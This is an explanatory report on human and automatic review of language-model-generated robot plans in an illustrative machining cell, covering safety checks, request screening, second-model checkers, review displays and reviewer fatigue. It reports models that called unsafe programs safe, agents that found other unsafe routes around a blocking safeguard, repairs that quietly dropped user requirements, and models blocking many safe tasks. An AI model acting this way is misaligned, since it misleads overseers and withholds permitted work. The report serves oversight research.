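A path can avoid every object in the simulation and still be dangerous to a person, whom the simulation usually doesn't include. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, built checks for this on top of a system in which people without robotics training describe a task and GPT-4o writes the program. The software simulates the program and runs five checks on the resulting motion:

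- **Space use:** whether the arm sweeps through more than half of its permitted space, or leaves it.
- **Collision:** how close the gripper comes to objects.
- **Speed:** how fast each part of the arm moves.
- **Tool direction:** whether the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, which the researchers call "spearing".
- **Pinch points:** whether parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand.

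Each check returns "OK", a warning or an error. The user can then press a button that sends the problem and a suggested remedy to the language model, which rewrites the program.

The researchers first tested whether they could put the rules in the model's prompt instead of running separate checks. They scored each program from 0 to 10, with up to two points per check. Over three tasks, programs averaged 6.3 with the rules in the prompt and 7.7 with separate checks. With the rules in the prompt, the model stopped after an average of 2.3 attempts, and it had often described its program as safe when the simulated motion still contained collisions or excessive speed. With separate checks, it used all five attempts.

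They then had 18 people program a real arm, some with the checks and some without:

| Task | Average score with checks | Average score without checks | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | Yes |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | Yes |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | No |

These scores measure compliance with the same five checks that produced the feedback, so they show that the feedback made the motion safer by those criteria, but not that people completed more tasks. The sample was small, robotics experts had not validated the checks, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A current model might follow rules in its prompt more reliably, but measuring the motion would still give stronger evidence than asking the model whether a program is safe.

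Pinch points often remained after every attempt in the first test. Kim, White and colleagues partly blame the small set of skills and the arm's starting position, which left the model few other movements to choose from. People also used the repair button in different ways. One participant admitted to pressing it without analysing the changes. Another found that the robot got stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved over.

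In the bracket plan, the tool-direction check flags step 3, in which the gripper enters the machine fingers first at full speed. The planner reduces the speed to 0.25 metres per second. Behind a fence, the lower speed mainly protects the vise and gripper. The five checks measure how the arm moves, so they don't account for what it is carrying, such as a blank with sharp edges.

### Screening the request

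None of these checks tests whether the request itself is sensible. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which examines the request before any planning begins. SafeGate is designed for household robots and draws on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots.

A language model first lists the hazards it can foresee from the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. Software then tries to match each hazard to a human-written template for preventing it. Following fixed rules, the system rejects the request if a severe hazard can't be prevented, refers it to a person if critical information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise authorises it.

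For an authorised request, the software combines the templates into a task safety contract, which has three kinds of condition. An invariant must hold throughout, such as "at most one arm is in machine 1". A guard must hold before a particular action, such as "door 1 is closed before cutting starts". An abort condition must never become true, and the robot halts if it does. Before the robot moves, the software tests the plan against the contract at every step. If the planner can't repair a failing plan within a set number of attempts, the software rejects it.

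Obi and colleagues tested the first part, up to the decision, on 230 synthetic tasks, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and 47 were ambiguous. In these results, "blocked" includes tasks referred to a person.

| System | Unsafe tasks wrongly passed, of 100 | Safe tasks wrongly blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
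| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

Two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, check commands or plans against rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SELP, which assumes the request is safe and focuses on the plan.

A result of 0 in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The same team wrote the initial templates and supplied the test set, so SafeGate may do worse on hazards they didn't think of. It was weaker on ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask. It asked in 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. The researchers also tested the contracts on a real robot but reported only qualitative results.

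The larger the share of safe tasks a check blocks, the more work it creates for reviewers. If a check blocked 6 in every 83 sound plans, it would stop about 28 of the illustrative cell's 392 each shift. A person would need 42 minutes to read them, on top of the hour for the 40 referrals.

### When a repair changes the job

A planner that repairs a plan to pass a check may also drop something the user wanted. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a request for two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. After the software reported a collision, the language model sometimes made the trucks go one after the other. The new plan was safe and passed the checks, but it no longer did what the user asked, and the paper counts these cases as failures.

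Software can also change a plan directly. In SHRIMP, by Schroder and colleagues, software checks each plan for misplaced grasps and for collisions between the arms or with objects. If a check fails, the software corrects the gripper's position, inserts a retreat or raises the arm's path. These corrections are reasonable, but they mean that the checking software has partly produced the plan the reviewer approves. The cell should record each change so that the reviewer can find it.

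Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. The safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to act. A robot planner with a short list of skills has fewer such options, but the cell should still limit the number of repairs and compare the final plan with the original request.

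### A second language model as checker

That comparison is hard to write as a formal rule, so developers often give it to a second language model. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested four models as judges of household tasks, such as making a sandwich. In a single pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the faulty steps, and 85% to 100% of the steps they flagged were faulty. A rule-based program found only 22% of the faulty steps. The models tended to miss cases where someone picked up an object long before it was needed, and they sometimes flagged necessary preparation as redundant.

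But people produced those faulty steps, so the study doesn't show how well a model finds errors made by another model, which may have the same weaknesses.

Suppose a second model writes its own plan for each job in the illustrative cell, and a flawed plan gets through only if both models get the job wrong. Each model is wrong on 2% of jobs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of jobs, so about one flawed plan gets through every six shifts. If the second model repeats half of the planner's errors, four get through every shift.

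Different AI models' measured errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

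Asking the planner to check its own work is worse still. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced the answer itself, even though it wasn't told this, so starting a new conversation didn't make the check independent. The models were small and open, and the visual task was difficult, so the rates may not apply to robot plans.

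Review by a different model can help if that model is capable enough. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different leading model raised the figure to 56.7%. This wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper, lighter model did no better than the original. Even the best combination missed more than 40% of the errors.

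The checker also needs different information. Even two unrelated models will make the same mistake if they read the same wrong record.

A second model is therefore useful for flagging more plans for human review, but its approval is weak evidence that a plan is sound and should never override a failed formal check.

### The flaw that remains

After the repairs, the bracket plan reads:

1. Arm A picks blank 14 from the tray.
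2. The cell waits until door 1 is open and arm B is outside machine 1.
3. Arm A places the blank in vise 1, entering 60 mm above the jaws at 0.25 metres per second.
4. Vise 1 closes with a force of 15 kilonewtons.
5. Arm A lets go and withdraws.
6. Door 1 closes.
7. Machine 1 starts cutting program 208.

The plan now passes every check, but it uses the wrong machine. The bracket blanks arrive with two faces ground smooth, and the customer rejects parts with marks on those faces. Vise 1 has hard steel jaws that would mark them, while vise 2 has soft aluminium jaws, which the operators fitted for an earlier job with the same problem.

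The cell's records don't list jaw type, so the two vises appear identical in them. The order gives the alloy, dimensions and cutting program, but doesn't mention the ground faces. A second language model given the same order and records would have no basis for rejecting the plan.

Because this is the first plan for a new part, the cell sends it to a person for review. An operator who worked on the earlier job could notice the mistake if the screen clearly shows which vise the plan uses. An engineer could then add the jaw type to the records and write a precondition requiring soft jaws for ground faces. Software would catch this error in every later plan, as long as someone updates the record whenever the jaws change.

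## Showing a plan so that a reviewer can find its errors

The bracket plan has passed every automatic check, so a reviewer has about 90 seconds to notice that vise 1 will mark the ground faces. Whether the reviewer notices depends partly on the display. A list of steps shows which vise the plan uses but not how close the gripper comes to the jaws. A preview of the movement shows that distance, but if both vises look alike, the reviewer can't tell which one the plan uses.

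Language models repeatedly make a few kinds of planning error. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans that five small models wrote for 71 instructions and found missing steps, steps in the wrong order and unnecessary steps. The plans left out 10 or 11 necessary actions on average, including safety checks and preparation. Current planners are far more capable and should omit far fewer. Missing steps are still the hardest errors for a reviewer to find, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

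| Display | Errors that become visible | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Wrong part, machine or order in a short plan | Wrong positions, speeds and forces; unsafe movement |
| Robot code | Wrong values, loops and conditions, for someone who can read them | The arm's actual path; mistakes in calculated positions |
| Behaviour tree | A wrong response to a failed step | Mistakes in the code behind each action |
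| Step list that opens to lower levels | Wrong part or order at the top; wrong position or arm below | Anything in a step the reviewer doesn't open |
| Simulated playback | Impossible steps, dropped objects, collisions | Anything missing from the simulation |
| Augmented-reality preview | Collisions with real objects around the arm | Wrong part or purpose; objects out of sight |
| List of changes from an approved plan | Edits that nobody requested | Unchanged steps that are wrong for the new part |

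### Text, code and behaviour trees

Plain text is quick to read, but a phrase such as "load the bracket into vise 1" leaves out the wait for the door and the height at which the arm enters. Code includes these details. *From Vague Instructions to Task Plans* (Mehri Shervedani, Walter and Žefran, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a household plan as Python code and prints it in a terminal window. The user confirms the plan or asks for changes, and the model rewrites it until the user is satisfied.

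Mehri Shervedani and colleagues argue that users can review a plan without programming expertise, because a line such as SliceObject('Apple', 'Knife') is easy to understand. That is reasonable for a plain list of skills, but much less so for code that calculates the position of each blank from its row and column. They also expect the user to check that every skill and object exists, but software can do this faster and more reliably.

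A behaviour tree makes it easier for a reviewer to see what happens when a step, such as a grasp, fails. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) explains that each action or condition returns success, failure or "running" when the controller reaches it, and that the branching points use these results to select what runs next.

Practitioners in *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) said behaviour trees were easier to understand than state machines, which describe a robot as a set of modes and the transitions between them. One respondent found large trees intimidating, especially very detailed ones. These are opinions about readability, and nobody counted the errors that readers found.

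Trees can also hide errors inside their actions. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) points out that developers write an important part of the robot's behaviour as code within custom actions, and the graphical tools can't display that code. If the code sets the clamping force, an action labelled "close vise 1" looks the same whether the force is 15 or 40 kilonewtons.

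### Correcting a behaviour tree in ordinary language

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) makes the positions in a tree readable as well. The system builds the tree from one video of a person doing the task and replaces each numerical position with three labels: the nearest reference point, whether the tool is above, touching or below that point, and how far the tool turns. The user reads the tree and asks for changes aloud, and GPT-4o edits the tree.

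In a pouring task, the vision software placed the jug's spout below the rim of the glass, so the jug hit the glass. A researcher asked the system to pour without touching the glass, and the model changed "below" to "above". A wrong word like this is much easier to spot than a wrong number in a table of coordinates.

The labels are coarse, however. "Above" covers any height over 10 mm, so the bracket plan would have the same label whether the gripper entered 20 mm or 60 mm above the jaws, although at 20 mm the blank hits the vise. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to open the label and see the height.

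Ten people then used the system to extend a cleaning plan to a whole tray. They made 24 requests, and rated four of the resulting edits partly satisfying and three unsatisfactory. Some edits included changes that nobody had asked for. Everyone got a working plan, after an average of 2.4 requests, and could restore the previous version when an edit went wrong.

Merlo and colleagues also tested 20 requests to pour more or less water, and judged 17 of the edits satisfactory. When the request was to leave "a little less space in the glass", the model reduced the pouring angle, which would leave more space. A reviewer who asks for a correction therefore has to read the new plan too. The people cleaning the tray knew exactly what the finished plan had to do, so their success shows that people can use ordinary language to correct a problem they know about, but not how often they would have noticed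 one they didn't.

### Does seeing the steps help?

SHRIMP, the system that Schroder and colleagues built, combines an expandable step list with a physics simulation. The user can play the whole plan or one step at a time, edit a step's values, and return to earlier plans. To find out how much the step list contributes, the researchers asked 35 people to plan a kitchen task, such as setting a table, with three versions of the interface:

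- The full version let people open, play and edit individual steps.
- The view-only version listed the main steps, with the arm and object for each.
- The version without a plan let people change the robot's behaviour only by rewording their request.

People could run a simulation in all three versions. They felt more in control with the full version than with the one that had no visible plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale) and rated it as more transparent (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). The view-only version didn't differ significantly from the other two on these measures, so displaying the main steps alone may not be enough to improve either.

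The full version had a higher average task load than the view-only version (37.86 compared with 29.92), but the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. Usability and task success did not differ significantly between the versions.

Participants' ratings of how in control they felt don't measure whether they caught errors. Someone who had misread a plan could sincerely agree with a rated statement such as "It is clear to me what the robot does". The researchers didn't plant errors and count how many people found them. The closest objective measure was task success, which showed no clear benefit even though people revised their plans nearly twice as often with the full version as without a plan. The participants were also novices working with a few kitchen objects. A trained machine operator might find the extra detail less tiring and have a better idea of which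 steps to open.

Six participants reported that similar prompts produced different plans. One had given the same prompts in all three trials and couldn't understand why only the first succeeded. Sometimes the model changed the order of the steps, which left the arm in a position from which it couldn't reach its target. A reviewer in a factory therefore has to judge each new plan on its own merits, because an earlier good plan for the same request is only weak evidence that the new one is good.

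### Experiments that count missed errors

In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) measured error detection directly by asking 93 people to predict whether robot plans would succeed. Participants first watched either a simulation of the plan or only a video of the scanned scene. The simulation improved accuracy by up to 18% for plans that failed because a step was impossible when the robot reached it. In one such plan, a one-armed robot picked up a mug and then had no free hand to open the fridge. A person with two hands might well do these steps in that order, so the mistake is easy to miss in a written plan.

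For plans in which every step ran but the result could be wrong, the improvement was not statistically significant. The bracket plan has this kind of flaw. Only two of the five scenarios concerned the result, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The simulation could also display an error message when a step failed, which may account for some of the improvement on impossible steps. Software that checks preconditions would find those failures without a person.

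Playback also shows only the effects that the simulation includes. In Gauthier and colleagues' system, slicing a vegetable changes its text description but not its appearance. Similarly, a simulation of the bracket plan would show two undamaged ground faces after vise 1 had closed on them, unless someone had modelled the damage.

An augmented-reality headset draws the planned movement over the wearer's view of the real cell. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested one with 32 people. Each person judged whether 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table, using three methods:

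| Method | Correct judgements | Average time per movement |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 seconds |
| Monitor with a 3D model | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| Watching the real arm with a stop button | 60% | Not comparable |

The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm. Everyone used the stop button first, so practice may explain part of the headset's advantage over the button. The headset's advantage over the monitor is more convincing, because Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of those two. Even so, people wearing the headset misjudged about one movement in four. The 2017 headset had a small field of view and couldn't hide the virtual arm behind real objects, so newer headsets may perform better. *ROS2MR* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality system, still cites this experiment as evidence for such previews.

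Software should be better than a person at finding collisions with objects in its model. The headset is more useful for objects missing from the model, such as a spanner in machine 1, as long as the wearer can see inside. Too many virtual arms can make such objects harder to see. In a pilot with six people, *ReachVox* (2025) found that overlaid transparent poses helped participants judge how much space the robot needed, but cluttered the view and covered important areas.

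### Listing what has changed

A list of changes from the last approved plan saves reading time and exposes unrequested edits like those in the cleaning experiment, but it could mislead the reviewer of the bracket plan. Suppose the last approved plan loaded a plain steel plate into vise 1. The list would include the new blank and cutting program but not the vise, because both plans use the same one. The reviewer could then miss that vise 1 is wrong for the bracket, which, unlike the plate, has ground faces to protect.

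Comparing the bracket plan with the earlier job that needed soft jaws would show the change from vise 2 to vise 1. Reviewers can't rely on software to choose that job, because the bracket order doesn't mention ground faces, so they should be able to choose the earlier plan themselves and keep the full list of steps in view. Schroder et al. and Merlo et al. both let users return to earlier versions, but neither team measured whether a list of changes helps people catch errors.

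### When there is no readable plan

A vision-language-action model may produce no steps to review. A person can still compare its goal, such as "put the bracket blank in vise 2", with the order before approving it. The person can also approve the work area and the limits on speed and force. The fixed safety layer can enforce the area and the limits, but not the choice of blank.

Some models also write sub-task text, such as "now pick up the blank", before the arm moves. Approving this text is useful only if it describes what the arm then does.

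*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot's movements often don't match the plan its model writes. On familiar tasks, the model's text was always correct and most failures came from the movement. In one example, the text named a can of soup and the arm grasped the cream cheese. The paper's method generates ten candidate movements, simulates them, and uses a second model to compare each predicted result with the text. The robot carries out the first movement that matches.

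With this check, the robot succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks, but only 45% when the camera angle and background changed. All tests ran in simulation, where Wu and colleagues could predict the result of a movement with high accuracy. A real cell would need a digital twin or a learned model that predicts well enough to tell a good grasp from a bad one.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the mismatch in DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before each short series of movements. They ran 1,509 simulated episodes and checked what the gripper did after the text stated an intention to grasp or release:

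| Gripper movement after the text | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% |
| No more than 2 mm | 76.1% |

A motionless gripper doesn't always contradict the text, because the arm may still be approaching the object. When the gripper did move, it moved in the stated direction in only 37.5% of cases. After text about releasing an object, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

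Correcting the text didn't improve the robot's performance either. Karnik and colleagues raised the accuracy of statements about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed between 78% and 79%. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning and in 90% when they replaced it with gibberish, which was not a significant difference. Changing the text did alter some movements, but not consistently in the direction the new text described. A reviewer who corrected this model's text would have had little control over the arm.

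The same researchers got a different result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. Correcting its text led the simulated car to brake more, and the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult scenes. Developers therefore have to measure how each model's text affects its movement.

Agreement between the text and the movement doesn't prove that the text guided the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain that a model can select its action in some other way and produce text that happens to fit. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the predicted path even when the explanation was no better or didn't match the scene.

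A factory can test whether the plan's text controls the arm by changing the text in simulation. If an engineer replaces "vise 1" with "vise 2" and the arm still goes to vise 1, approving the text gives the reviewer no control over the destination. In that case, the factory should have a separate planner choose the vise and let the model handle only the movement.

### A review screen for the bracket plan

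The review screen has to show, in one place, that the bracket has ground faces and that vise 1 has hard steel jaws. The cell's records contain neither fact. The customer's drawing can show the first, and a current photograph of the vise can show the second, at least to a reviewer who can tell the two sets of jaws apart.

| Part of the screen | Content for the bracket plan |
|---|---|
| Request | The order in its original words and the customer's drawing, including surface finish |
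| Steps | All seven steps, with the blank, machine and vise easy to see; positions, speeds and forces one click away |
| Current state | Recent photographs of blank 14 and the open jaws of vise 1 |
| Changes | Differences from an earlier plan that the reviewer can select, and every automatic repair |
| Checks | The rules the plan passed, and a note that they don't cover how the vise affects the part's surface |
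| Playback | The simulated movement, starting at any step |
| Decision | Approve, correct or reject |

The drawing and the photograph should appear beside step 3, where the arm places the blank in the vise. If they are on separate pages, the reviewer has to remember one while looking for the other. Engineers must write the note about surface damage themselves, because software can't report a missing jaw type unless someone has specified that jaw type matters.

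The original request matters because an error may occur before planning starts, as with the mistranslated priority rule in Ko and Lin's tests. Their decision summary first shows whether the evidence is complete and the mandatory limits are met, then gives results, anomalies and the time required. This order is sensible because a reviewer shouldn't spend any of the 90 seconds on a plan that the cell would have to reject anyway.

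The planner's explanation should be less prominent. An explanation such as "Vise 1 is free and fits the blank" would be true but would draw attention away from the jaws. In the Stuttgart experiment with conveyors, raters found the model's reasons plausible even when most of its commands were wrong.

If the operator notices the problem and selects vise 2, five of the seven steps have to change. Vise 2 is in machine 2, so the arm must wait for a different door to open, arm B must stay out of a different machine, and cutting must start in that machine. If the operator could change only step 3, the arm would wait for door 1 and then move towards machine 2, whose door might be closed. The soft jaws may also need a lower clamping force. The planner should therefore revise the whole plan, and the software should repeat its checks and show the operator every change before asking for approval.

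## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

A good screen shows the bracket's ground faces and the hard jaws of vise 1 side by side, but the operator still has to notice the conflict, perhaps in the thirtieth plan of the shift. Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines and procedures, suggests that noticing conflicts gets harder as the AI planner improves.

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem for process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs require knowing the process well, but people learn it by controlling it themselves, which the automation now does.

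Bainbridge called it impossible for people to monitor a computer that makes decisions because their own judgement isn't good enough, since they have no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept. Reviewers in the illustrative cell are better off, because an experienced operator could plan any of its loading jobs and knows what a good plan looks like. However, they may stop checking for bad plans.

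### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. Two rates measure a reviewer's performance. The hit rate is the share of flawed plans that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. A factory needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected every plan would have a hit rate of 100%.

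Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A reviewer with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 2.3.

Suppose that reviewer's hit rate falls to 40%. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.5%, d′ is still 2.3. The reviewer can tell good plans from bad as well as before but is more willing to approve plans, perhaps because the shift is behind schedule. If the false-alarm rate is still 5%, d′ has dropped to 1.4, and the reviewer has become worse at telling good plans from bad. Tiredness or missing information could cause that. Removing the pressure to approve would help the first reviewer but probably not the second.

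### Automation bias

Automation bias can make a reviewer accept a wrong plan despite evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a strict measure of this bias, which is how often people who first reached the right judgement abandon it after seeing wrong advice from the system. The method requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which few plan reviewers do.

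The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This is another reason to have the planner revise the bracket plan once the operator picks vise 2, because approving the plan would be much easier than editing five steps by hand.

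Experts may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way. A machine operator reviewing loading plans is closer to these experts than to the online workers, though 13 studies are too few to be sure that experts are less prone to the bias.

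### Complacency and approval fatigue

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. An operator who reviews plans between clearing jams and refilling the tray is in this situation.

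Software developers have left a long record of similar work, because many now review code written by AI agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half:

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
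| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on specific lines of code also fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. The longer wait was probably due to a growing queue, since people were writing less about each change.

The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Neither finding rules out an improvement in the agents' code, since better code would also need fewer comments.

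A closely related problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after many requests. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer of all 400 plans in the illustrative cell would approve 98% of them.

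A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

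Anthropic published these results to explain why the classifier would replace manual approval by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting real projects might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% is the more useful result for factories, because all the testers worked under the same artificial conditions.

Users scrutinized plans more than single commands, and rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. That figure doesn't measure how often users caught errors, since a user can reject a sound plan after a change of mind.

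Factory review differs from these permission requests. A developer may answer hundreds of requests a day, while the operator in the illustrative cell receives five plans an hour. The operator also handles the blanks and vises every day and may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code. But rejecting a plan can leave an arm and a machine idle, which puts more pressure on the operator to approve. Nobody can undo a cut in an expensive blank, either. The software figures show how attention can decline, but a factory has to measure the hit rate in its own cell.

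### Rare flaws and silent flaws

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, doesn't last long. Bainbridge, citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. If one person read every plan in the illustrative cell, they would see about one flawed plan an hour, among 49 sound ones. Bainbridge proposed that automatic alarms detect rare abnormalities instead. Alarms can detect a door that fails to open, but the bracket plan doesn't trigger any.

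In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made a check fail, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers recorded what people did, where they looked, their heart signals, and how confident they said they were.

People readily found the faults behind failed checks but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Counting clicks or reading time would therefore have been a poor way to tell whether they had caught anything.

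An operator could replay the whole movement in the bracket plan, see that nothing collides, and confidently approve the plan without noticing that it uses the wrong vise. Better displays don't necessarily correct that confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

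### Loss of skill and situation awareness

A reviewer also has to know what is happening in the cell, such as which vise has soft jaws today. Researchers call this situation awareness. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A reviewer called over from another machine to approve a plan in 90 seconds doesn't have time to do this.

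Skill fades more slowly, but after a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have had the chance to learn it that way.

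A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action (+0.68 and −0.90), although the −0.90 figure is based on only a few experiments. An AI planner chooses the action, so its reviewers are in the riskier situation.

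One of the 18 experiments involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm with different kinds of automation, in routine operation and when something went wrong. As automation increased, routine performance improved and perceived workload fell, but situation awareness got worse. All three correlations were 1 or −1, which means the conditions ranked in perfect order on each measure but doesn't show how large the differences were.

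Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. A two-arm cell is much simpler than the power stations and aircraft in this debate, so the general pattern probably applies to it. The exact correlations may not apply, and most participants were students.

### What happens when people edit a plan before it runs

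*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing as a way to keep reviewers involved. In the study, 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as changing currency and booking a flight. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. Half the participants could edit the plan before it ran, and half had to accept it. Within each half, some approved or corrected every action during the run, while the others let it run automatically.

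The researchers scored the final plans from 1 to 5. The three correct plans scored 5.0 before editing and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterward. Of the three flawed plans, the one for a pair of currency transactions improved from 2.0 to about 2.4, another got slightly worse, and the third hardly changed. On average over all six tasks, people who could edit ended up with worse plans than people who couldn't.

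Task results followed a similar pattern. The plan for setting an alarm was correct, and the agent got the right result in 89% to 95% of cases without editing and 75% to 82% with it. The original plan for the currency transactions combined two transactions in one step, so the agent always missed one. Editing raised success from zero to between 10% and 13%.

Editing also didn't help people judge which plans to trust. Whether or not they could edit, people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one in only about half of all cases. Among those who couldn't edit, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the plan. Those who could edit had a heavier mental workload and less confidence in the plans.

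Approving each action during the run gave somewhat better results. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could correct the actions. They could see which itinerary the agent had chosen, while the error was not visible in the plan. In a robot cell, the equivalent is for a person to approve a risky step just before the robot performs it.

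He et al. used GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, and recruited their participants online. They also counted a step with two actions as a flaw, a rule that participants had only just learned. A machine operator should do better when reviewing a loading plan. Even so, the experiment shows that a false alarm can waste time and also lead a reviewer to introduce a flaw while "correcting" a sound plan. The repeated automatic checks may not catch that flaw.

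### What overload does in the illustrative cell

Suppose reviewers in the illustrative cell catch 75% of the flawed plans they review when they have enough time, but only 40% when they are overloaded. Suppose also that the 40 referred plans include 4 of the shift's 8 flawed plans. These numbers are invented, like the others for this cell.

| Method | Reading time | Flaws caught | Flaws missed in review | Flaws never read | Flawed plans that run |
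|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 plans, enough reviewers | 10 hours | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All 400 plans, one overloaded reviewer | 8 hours | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0 | About 5 |
| 40 referred plans | 1 hour | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

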